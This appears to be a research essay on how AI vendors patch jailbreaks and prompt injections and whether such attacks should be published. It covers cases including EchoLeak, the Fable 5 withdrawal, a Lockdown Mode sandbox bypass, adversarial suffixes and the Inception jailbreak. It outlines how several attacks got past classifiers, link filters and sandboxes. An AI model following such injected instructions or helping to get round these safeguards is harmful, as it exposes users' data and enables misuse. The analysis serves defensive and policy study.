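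Closing an account causes no extra refusals for other customers, although the vendor may shut out someone innocent. But the jailbreak still works. The attacker can open another account unless the vendor checks identities, and anyone else who knows the prompt can keep using it. Closing accounts is therefore most useful while only a few people know the jailbreak, and it loses most of its value once the jailbreak is published.

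Banning accounts is close to useless against prompt injection. The attacker only sends an email or edits a web page and may have no account with the vendor, while the misbehavior occurs in the victim's account.

### Filters, instructions and classifiers

The next-fastest repairs change what surrounds the model. A vendor can write a filter that rejects text matching a known attack, or add a warning to the instructions the model receives with each request. With more time, the vendor can train a safeguard classifier on examples of the attack.

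*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared these options. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, started from the view that no defence stops every jailbreak, so a vendor should learn to block whole families of attacks after seeing a few examples. They tested six known jailbreaking strategies on three language models, each with a small classifier screening the requests. The defender saw a few successful examples of each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the defences learned from these imitations and from real ChatGPT users' harmless requests.

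The team tested each defence on new attacks of the same kind and on variants the defender had not seen, with an altered format or an extra layer of disguise. Given one example of each attack strategy, a filter made of text-matching rules cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold. It did noticeably worse on the unseen variants, as expected from rules that match particular strings.

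Adding protective text to the user's message worked better than both the filter and the retrained classifier when the defences had only the original examples to learn from. But it barely improved as the imitations accumulated, and the classifier overtook it. A vendor could reasonably use protective text on the first day and replace it with a classifier once the classifier works better.

The classifier did best overall. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate by an average of 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unseen variants. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. Without them, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

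In the experiment, this protection hardly increased the number of harmless requests refused, but that result is probably too favourable. The researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their original level, and they drew the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection. They acknowledge that the classifier may have learned what that collection looks like. The collection had also been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so it would contain few of the requests that are hardest to judge, such as a programmer asking about a security hole in their own code.

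The unseen variants were also an easier test than a real attacker would be. The team chose them in advance, whereas an attacker can keep changing a prompt until the new classifier lets it through. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage, because the vendor has to observe a jailbreak before blocking it. If a single answer could cause serious harm, the repair may come too late. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones.

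Google is less hopeful about quick fixes. It has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They dispute Google's claim, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng's team reported.

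Google and its critics seem to be talking about different tasks. Blocking one technique can be quick, while making a model that resists techniques nobody has tried yet is a long-term problem. Some evidence for Google's side comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A vendor that fixes one of those in a week still has many left, but that is a poor reason to leave a reported jailbreak open while working on the long-term problem.

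### Retraining the model

Retraining changes how the model itself responds, so it can help where a classifier misses an attack. A vendor also has tools between a text filter and full retraining. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would make the model less useful to people developing rival AI systems, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The methods it listed were prompt modification, steering vectors (adjustments to a model's internal activity while it runs) and a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of the model's parameters. Anthropic estimated that these measures, which were not meant to block jailbreaks, would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

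Retraining is also less certain to work than the premise assumes. Peng and colleagues note that people had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of their release. One of those defences alters a model's internal workings to remove its ability to produce harmful output. A vendor can spend weeks retraining a model and still have the next technique break it. Retraining may also make the model refuse too much, so the vendor has to test for that before release.

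Some jailbreaks, however, may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft jailbreak severity scale allows a higher rating when an attack exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. For instance, an attack that relies on a model's ability to follow complicated instructions would be hard to prevent without making the model worse at following them.

### Withdrawing the model: Claude Fable 5

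A vendor can take a hosted model offline faster than it can write a good filter. Withdrawal stops every jailbreak of that model at once, but it also stops the model from answering legitimate requests. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch, and the repair that followed is the best public example of how a vendor patches a jailbreak.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners received it, for defensive security work. Fable 5's classifiers blocked hacking requests and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

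Anthropic had also set those classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A weak jailbreak then gets only the harmless requests in that margin past the classifier, and an attacker needs a much better one to get a dangerous request through. In its launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models on Friday 12 June, requiring Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable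 way to check nationality in real time.

Over about the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The company says the classifier stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

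Anthropic describes no change to the model itself, so by its account the fix was a classifier. That work took at most 19 days, a period that also included the review and the government's decision. Rapid7's default deadline of about 60 days would have left ample time.

The figure of over 99% covers one technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a determined attacker who varies the prompt, a situation in which Peng's classifier did worse. An attacker can also repeat attempts. If 1% got through and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be about 63%. Even then, the attacker might gain little, because Anthropic says that in the small remainder of cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help.

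### Was the Fable 5 jailbreak serious?

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak had exposed no special capability. In its tests, many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers had obtained routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

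The company had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models and benefit from understating their severity, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Anthropic's incentive was stronger than usual because its newest models were off the market until the government was satisfied.

Anthropic did name the models, including two of its competitors' models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. But Anthropic says only that the government's testers tested the safeguards, not that they also ran the weaker models. It also doesn't say how it prompted those models, and a model may find a flaw more easily when the tester already knows where it is. Even a fair comparison would show only that weaker models could match what the Amazon researchers got, which may be less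 than the technique could have produced on harder targets.

Fable 5 now sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the fix did very little to address this particular report. The new classifier may still stop people from using the technique for something worse, but it inconveniences users either way.

### What the classifier cost

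Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The rate was already high before this change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article published before the models came back, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

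A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) soon after launch that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers to respond to new threats. A vendor under pressure will tend to block too much, because it can quickly check that a known attack no longer works but needs more time to separate harmless requests from similar harmful ones.

A vendor can later restore some of the legitimate uses that a safeguard blocks, as Anthropic did with the biology safeguards on the same model. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. People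 could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

A working prompt speeds up these repairs, because the vendor can train on it and check whether the new classifier stops it. A private report provides the same benefit. Publication may pressure the vendor to act quickly, but that could also produce a cruder classifier that wrongly refuses more requests.

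### Prompt injections and the software around the model

A prompt injection can steal data only if the system reads the attacker's text, has access to private data, and has some way of sending it out. A vendor can stop the theft by removing any one of these, even if the model would still follow the planted instruction.

Microsoft (2025) describes several layers of defence. Some make the model less likely to obey outside text, for example by marking that text as untrusted, and others try to detect injections. Another limits the damage through controls on data, requests for the user's consent, and fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data. Microsoft advises organisations building AI agents to expect some attacks to succeed, give an agent as few permissions as possible, withdraw each one after use, and ask the user to confirm risky actions.

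#### EchoLeak

The best-known test of this approach involved Microsoft's own product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. The victim did not have to open the message or click anything. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, the assistant found the email, followed the instructions in it, and sent private information to the attacker's server. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and its catalogue number is CVE-2025-32711.

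*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past each of Copilot's protections. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email. A filter that should have removed outside links from Copilot's answers failed to recognise one kind of link. A rule limiting which websites the page could contact also failed, because one of the permitted Microsoft services would pass the request on. The attack needed all three gaps, so Microsoft could have prevented the automatic theft by closing either of the last two, without changing the classifier.

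The repairs Reddy and Gujral describe are in those surrounding parts. Microsoft changed Copilot to strip certain links and embedded images from outside content. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from the assistant in some settings. These changes have a different drawback for users than refusals do, since an assistant that ignores outside email may miss information its user needs.

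Microsoft deployed the fix for EchoLeak on its servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its account on 11 June, the day the official advisory came out. Customers did not need to take any action, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

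Microsoft's repair required no retraining, yet it took much longer than the one for Fable 5. Rapid7's default deadline would have expired before Microsoft finished. The difference may reflect priorities, since Anthropic could not sell its model until it had satisfied the government. It also shows that a flaw's location does not reliably predict how long a vendor will take to fix it. The repair for ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's research feature, took longer than Fable 5's but less time than Microsoft's. Its finders reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

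Blocking one way of stealing data leaves the others open. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another way of stealing data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web reported that SearchLeak combined three bugs and could have let an attacker take emails, calendar entries and files after the victim clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link.

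#### The ChatGPT Lockdown Mode bypass

OpenAI has tried to close many of these routes at once with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive information. It was first available on business plans, and from June 2026 on personal accounts. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* lists what the setting limits or turns off, including live web access, images in answers, connections to outside services, file downloads and the mode in which ChatGPT acts on its own. OpenAI warns on its help page that a planted instruction can still reach the model and distort its answer. However, the model has fewer ways to send data to the attacker.

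Willison (2026) considered it an advantage that fixed rules enforce these limits. An attacker whose prompt makes one model misbehave may also be able to get past a second model that checks for attacks, but no prompt can open a blocked connection. He added that the existence of the mode implies ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because of what users give up.

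Fixed rules can have bugs too. Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode through a feature that displays web pages inside a ChatGPT conversation. The feature runs each page in a sandbox, a closed area meant to keep the page away from the user's data and the internet. OpenAI's software handled pop-up windows incorrectly, so a page could open one outside the sandbox. In the desktop application, an attacker could have taken chat data without the user clicking anything. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) dates OpenAI's fix to 18 September 2026 and the public disclosure to 5 November, seven weeks later.

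Retraining the model would not have repaired that sandbox, nor would it have fixed another ChatGPT leak that Check Point reported earlier in the year. In both cases the vendor had to correct ordinary software. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model in the earlier case operated on the assumption that its environment could not send data out, so it did not treat the leak as a transfer that it should resist or mention to the user.

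Flaws like these fit Metasploit's practice better than most AI findings do. The vendor can identify a faulty component, fix it and test whether the fix works, and the finder can then explain the mistake in public. But the component may still have other faults. A week before Check Point's disclosure, another company, Parameter Labs, described how an attacker could take over a user's account through a separate flaw in the same page-display feature.

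### Hosted models and open-weight copies

In all of these cases the vendor controlled the running system. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* notes that OpenAI fixed the Lockdown Mode bypass on its servers, although the flaw also affected an application that people install on their computers. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so once the vendor finishes a repair, no one is left using an unpatched version that a published attack could exploit. Repairs can lag somewhat when other companies also offer the model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

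Under this arrangement, users also cannot inspect the repair or decline it. A programmer who preferred Fable 5's original classifier, which had a lower rate of false alarms, could not keep using it. Customers may also be unable to tell whether an attack reached them before the fix. ShadowLeak sent the stolen data out from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not appear in the records of the victim's browser or company network.

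A vendor loses control of an open-weight model once people download the files. It can publish a safer version and ask everyone to switch, but it cannot change or delete the copies people already have. Closing accounts or withdrawing the model does not affect someone running it on their own machine, and that person can leave out a safeguard classifier because it is a separate program. Retraining can improve the next release, but a jailbreak of the old one will still work on the copies people keep, so the premise about retraining is too optimistic for those copies.

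Companies that run an open-weight model for their own customers can add classifiers, monitor use and close accounts, just as the vendor of a hosted model can. Someone who finds a jailbreak could usefully warn these companies before publishing it, although there may be too many of them to keep it secret. Their fixes also won't affect private copies of the model.

Prompt injections are easier to contain than jailbreaks on open-weight models, because the operator of an assistant usually wants to protect its users. A business that builds an email assistant on an open-weight model can remove the assistant's permission to contact outside websites, or require a person to approve each message, without changing the model's files. But every operator has to make that change separately. If the flaw is in a widely used program for building assistants, its maintainers can release one patch, which operators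 then have to install as with any other software.

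## What happened when jailbreaks and injections were published or withheld?

A vendor's fix may block only the reported technique. A published jailbreak can therefore do lasting damage if it works again after a small change or on the next model, and if people with harmful aims use it. The evidence on this comes from individual cases and a few studies of online forums and criminals.

### Open tools for attacking models

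The closest counterpart to Metasploit is garak, a free program that tests language models for weaknesses. Leon Derczynski, a computer scientist, started it in 2023, and NVIDIA now maintains it. The maintainers say garak does somewhat similar things to Metasploit, but for language models.

A user chooses a model, and garak sends it a large set of attack prompts, called probes. Detectors then check the answers for signs that an attack worked. Garak sends each prompt several times and reports how often the model failed. The probes include well-known jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to make a model reveal its training data. Many come from papers and forums, so garak often makes an already public attack easier to use, as Metasploit does with exploits from ExploitDB. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *garak* that what counts as a weakness depends on where an organisation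 uses a model. On that view, organisations need a way to look for problems themselves.

Microsoft released PyRIT, a kit for building attacks, in February 2024 for security professionals and engineers. It contains collections of harmful requests, tools that reword them, connections to different models, and scorers that judge the answers. It can also use one model to attack another over a whole conversation, changing the approach after each refusal. PyRIT began in 2022 as scripts for Microsoft's own red team, the staff who attack the company's AI products to find flaws. Microsoft said that in one test of a Copilot product, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. The company wanted other organisations to be able to test their systems in the same way. PyRIT saves attackers the same time, and because it can produce new prompts, a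 vendor can't neutralise it by blocking a fixed list.

Academic researchers published jailbreaks for a different reason, which was to make results reproducible. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained in *JailbreakBench* that nobody could reproduce earlier papers' results because those papers had withheld their prompts, kept their code closed or relied on commercial models that kept changing. They released 100 harmful requests, a standard way of scoring the answers, and a repository of the exact prompts that had jailbroken particular models. They judged that the release would do more good than harm, and they shared their results with leading AI companies before publishing.

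Some collections are more restricted. Mozilla founded 0DIN in 2024 to pay researchers who report flaws in AI models. It offers a scanner with more than 400 attack probes derived from bounty reports and security research (0DIN, 2025). A service like this can test a customer's model without publishing the prompts.

0DIN also publishes individual reports after a delay. One, on a low-severity jailbreak of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI, has a disclosure date of 19 March 2025 and a publication date of 14 November. The 240-day gap is four times Rapid7's default deadline. OpenAI and xAI had both released newer models by the time the report was published, so many people had already stopped using the ones it covered.

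### Old attacks as tests and training data

A vendor that keeps every jailbreak it has blocked can try them all on each new model and classifier before release. Software engineers call this a regression test, a check that an old fault has not come back. The test matters because a fix for one model may not carry over to the next. When the jailbreaks are public, customers and outside researchers can run the same test and compare vendors.

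A model that resists published attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute described tests of an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute used AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks containing planted instructions meant to hijack an agent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks that the institute's red team developed for this agent succeeded up to 81% of the time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in research on defences. They broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

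AI companies also hire people and use models such as OpenAI's GPT-Red to find new attacks, then train the next model to resist them, according to Fast Feed's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*. Charles Ye, an independent researcher who studies how models identify who is giving them instructions, sees "a real probability" that this weakness can't be solved.

Vendors can train on private reports too, so publication mainly helps people who would never receive one, such as the makers of small open-weight models and businesses that run their own classifiers. Publishing a prompt also spoils it as a test, because a model trained on it may handle it correctly without handling others any better.

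### The adversarial suffix of 2023

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, along with their code. The code automatically searches for suffixes, strings of words and symbols that make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search needs access to a model's internal workings, so the team ran it on open-weight models and then tried the suffixes on hosted ones. Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

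The team warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing. That August, Will Knight reported in Wired that each company had blocked the strings in the paper but did not know how to block such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent Knight new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and told him the team had thousands of them.

The vendors had fixed the examples, but the published code could generate more. This difference matters for any rule about publishing artifacts, because a single prompt loses most of its value once the vendor blocks it, while a program that generates prompts stays useful until the vendor finds a defence against the whole method. Zou and colleagues defended full publication by arguing that the method was simple and resembled earlier work, so any determined team could have found it.

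Within weeks, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) described a broader defence. The suffixes looked like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text could catch them. Other researchers then built attacks that produced readable text. Public code helped both groups work quickly.

The suffix attack also became a standard test. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) included it among the 18 attack methods in *HarmBench* and used it to train an open-weight model to refuse. The trained model resisted suffix attacks much better, but improved less against other kinds of attack. Even so, this is probably the clearest case of a published attack helping defenders, because it let researchers outside the large companies build and compare defences.

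*Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, explained why safety training fails and described several kinds of jailbreak. In the same month as the previous case, the researchers chose instead to leave out the prompts for their strongest attacks "to increase barriers to misuse" while OpenAI and Anthropic, whom they had told about their preliminary results, worked on the problem. This may have delayed casual users, but within a year other researchers had rebuilt several of the attacks from the descriptions and added them to public toolkits. The descriptions were probably the most useful part for the vendors' critics and competitors.

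### Inception

In April 2025 CERT/CC treated two jailbreaks much like software flaws. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes techniques that worked with almost the same wording on most of the leading chatbots. David Kuszmar had reported one, which uses fictional scenarios and which he called Inception, and Jacob Liddle had reported the other. CERT/CC outlined both methods in a few sentences and printed no working prompt. It considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but more dangerous because they affected so many products.

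CERT/CC notified Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so most vendors had 50 days, slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45, while X had 17.

What the vendors did with that time is unclear. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and "altered services to prevent the jailbreak". Yet the same notice lists seven vendors and records that only DeepSeek had sent a statement. DeepSeek called the report a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. The notice lists DeepSeek as affected by Inception in one place and as not affected in another. CERT/CC may have received informal assurances from other companies, but readers could not learn from the notice which products had changed or whether anyone had tested the changes. Rapid7, by contrast, named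 the firmware version that fixed Grandstream's telephones and checked the fix itself.

Three months earlier, CERT/CC had published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), about a jailbreak that relied on questions about a historical period. This jailbreak and Inception both place a harmful request in an imagined or distant setting. A vendor that blocked only the wording of the January jailbreak could easily have remained vulnerable to the April one.

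Kuszmar wrote about the subject again in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in July 2026. According to AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), he described several flaws that worked on nearly all major models, and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. He opened with an anecdote from autumn 2025, when he and a colleague were playing the video game Fortnite and its talking Darth Vader character explained how to make napalm. The anecdote illustrates that a weakness in a model can also appear in products that other companies build on it.

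*Anthropic* (2026), published in December by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reports that Kuszmar had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and that Anthropic marked his reports of those two as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. He argues that even a basic blocklist would have stopped them. He also complains that Anthropic did not answer his messages, and the company appears not to have replied in public.

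This is one researcher's account, and it leaves some questions open. Anthropic has replaced its models several times since April 2025, so it may have fixed the flaw in one model and seen it return in a later one. "Resolved" may have meant only that the company had closed the report. Anthropic aims its strictest classifiers at the most dangerous subjects, so it may have decided that the answers Kuszmar obtained did not justify refusing other users more often.

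If the account is accurate, though, a regression test would have caught the problem. Anthropic had the prompts and could have tried them on each new model, but customers couldn't because nobody had published them. Publishing the prompts would have exposed the failure sooner, but it would also have given a working jailbreak to anyone who wanted one.

### Flaws that finders reported privately first

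Other private reports led to repairs that the finders could not get around. Willison described a paper in which researchers recovered the hidden reasoning that vendors encrypt before sending it to users. All the vendors acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks afterwards. They then published extensive details, including examples of the reasoning they had extracted. Publishing at that point explained the flaw to readers with little risk, although a variant of the attack might still work.

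Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this is the normal result, and that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Getting the company's attention may be harder. The Verge Today's *Security researchers mindgard gaslit claude forbidden information* reports that Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, told Anthropic's user safety team about a jailbreak in mid-April 2026, following Anthropic's disclosure policy. Anthropic sent a form reply about a banned account, with a link for appeals.

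People who find prompt injections have more often followed the practice of software security, giving the vendor a deadline and publishing a write-up. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series called *The Month of AI Bugs*, which described flaws in many AI coding assistants, often with demonstrations. Some vendors had already fixed their flaws, but others had not. Microsoft, for instance, had patched a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let planted text make the assistant run commands on a programmer's computer. Rehberger published his findings on Devin, an AI programmer made by Cognition, more than 120 days after he reported them, without having heard of a fix.

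The two outcomes resemble those for the Grandstream telephones and Gogs. Rehberger could explain the attack with little risk to updated users once the vendor had repaired a component. When a component remained unrepaired, his readers at least learned to limit what the assistant could access. A jailbreak report doesn't give its likely victims similar advice on protecting themselves.

### Pliny the Liberator

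The best-known publisher of jailbreaks, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, usually posts one soon after a new model comes out and keeps a public collection of prompts on GitHub, sorted by vendor. Pliny has presented this as a way to show people what the models can really do.

In May 2024 Pliny went further and released a version of ChatGPT with a jailbreak built in, so users did not have to enter the prompt themselves. OpenAI soon removed it for breaking the company's rules. OpenAI could do this because the jailbroken version ran on its own service, but it had no way to withdraw the prompts that people had already copied.

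Within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" the model by getting around its safety layer, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic disputed the claim. Export controls introduced the same week led the company to suspend the model.

In July 2026 Pliny departed from this practice and withheld what Pliny claimed was a universal jailbreak. No public source appears to establish whether a vendor received the prompt, whether it was as broad as Pliny claimed, or whether it still works. Withholding the prompt kept it from people who might misuse it, but also kept everyone else from checking the claim, which anyone with an account can do when a jailbreak is posted publicly.

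### How long public jailbreaks keep working

The largest study of jailbreaks in circulation is "Do Anything Now" by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024). They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people posted on forums, chat servers and prompt-sharing sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested the prompts on six language models with requests in 13 forbidden categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm.

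Five jailbreak prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI could have found that prompt as easily as the researchers did, so being public was evidently not enough to get it fixed. A later version of GPT-3.5 resisted most of the collected prompts, but small changes in wording made some of them effective again. The study also identified 28 accounts that had kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days, so a vendor that blocked a prompt was often competing with people already working on its replacement.

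These results are for models from 2023, and vendors have since added much stronger safeguards. They also measure whether a model complied, so a high success rate can overstate how useful the answers would be to a criminal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that many published jailbreaks produced vague or wrong answers, and that those best at overcoming refusals tended to make the model less capable.

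### Who misuses them

Google has published direct evidence of attackers trying public jailbreaks. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), its threat intelligence staff reviewed how state-backed hackers and other groups had used its Gemini assistant. They found a handful of cases in which people copied public jailbreak prompts and added requests for things like ransomware. The attempts failed, and the attackers showed little persistence. Google was judging its own product and could count only the misuse it noticed, but the result suggests that a well-known prompt may be of little use against a vendor that has prepared for it.

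Criminals have done better when they adapted jailbreaks or paid someone else to do it. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) examined 212 criminal services built on language models. Some services used models without safeguards. Others gave customers access to an ordinary commercial model through a jailbreak, and the team recovered 182 prompts that bypassed such models' protections. Customers didn't need to know how the jailbreak worked, much as Metasploit's users don't need to understand an exploit to run it.

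A more recent case followed the same pattern with a much stronger model. In July 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) reported that other criminals began to test the jailbreak and share it. Because this jailbreak spread through a criminal community, a rule asking researchers to withhold their prompts would not have stopped it. But the case shows that some criminals will turn a working jailbreak into a product if they can get one.

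State-backed hackers can also write their own jailbreaks. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers got Claude to help by falsely presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic did not trace their approach to a published prompt.

There is less evidence about violent attackers. The man who blew up a Tesla truck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but OpenAI said the answers contained information already available online, and police described no jailbreak. No documented attack by an armed group appears to have depended on a published jailbreak. This is limited comfort, because investigators may not recover or release an attacker's conversations, and one successful attack could do much more harm than all the minor cases combined.

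### No controlled comparison

No study appears to have compared published jailbreaks with similar ones that their finders withheld. Such a study would have to separate jailbreaks that researchers report privately from those that nobody reports. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) notes that some people hoard a new jailbreak so that AI companies won't close it before they can use it. A hoarded jailbreak may last longer than a published one because the vendor doesn't know about it, so comparing the two wouldn't show whether a private report would have worked as well as publication.

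Finders also choose what to publish. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt held back their strongest prompts and described the rest, so a simple comparison of published and withheld prompts would mix the effect of publication with the strength of the attack. Defences have also changed, so prompts from 2023 and 2026 faced very different obstacles. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that January 2026 was the first time testers found no universal jailbreak in a system using Anthropic's defences.

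A vendor could make a better comparison from its own logs by taking jailbreaks of similar severity, noting which ones the finder published before the fix, and counting later attempts to use each. Only vendors have these logs, and none seems to have published such a count.

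## Which parts of the case for publishing exploits hold for AI?

Without a comparison of published and withheld jailbreaks, the case for publishing them rests largely on the older argument for publishing software exploits. That argument has five premises:

1. Attackers already have the technique or can soon rebuild it.
2. Publication shortens the time during which people are exposed.
3. Defenders need the working artifact, because a description is not enough.
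4. The vendor's fix closes the hole.
5. The people who could be harmed can protect themselves once they know.

People can favour publication without accepting all five premises. For example, no patch existed when Rapid7 released the Gogs module, but owners could still protect themselves by changing their settings. If a premise fails for AI, the case for publishing depends more on the others. Some of them are much stronger for prompt injections than for jailbreaks.

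### How Shevlane and Dafoe compared AI with software

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible English, but held back the full version because people could use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. OpenAI called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also drew on software security. Grover's developers, who had built a model to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it, argued that criminals could easily build their own, that defenders needed to know the attack, and that secrecy was a poor defence.

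Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether these arguments hold as well for AI as for software. They argue that publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. It therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Easy-to-use exploit code extends that zone to people with very little skill. How much publication helps defenders depends on what they already know, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

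A vendor can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks and send it out over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every building that had one. They thought many misuses of AI were more like the locks. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

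They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so a publication could make misuse worse and still be worthwhile.

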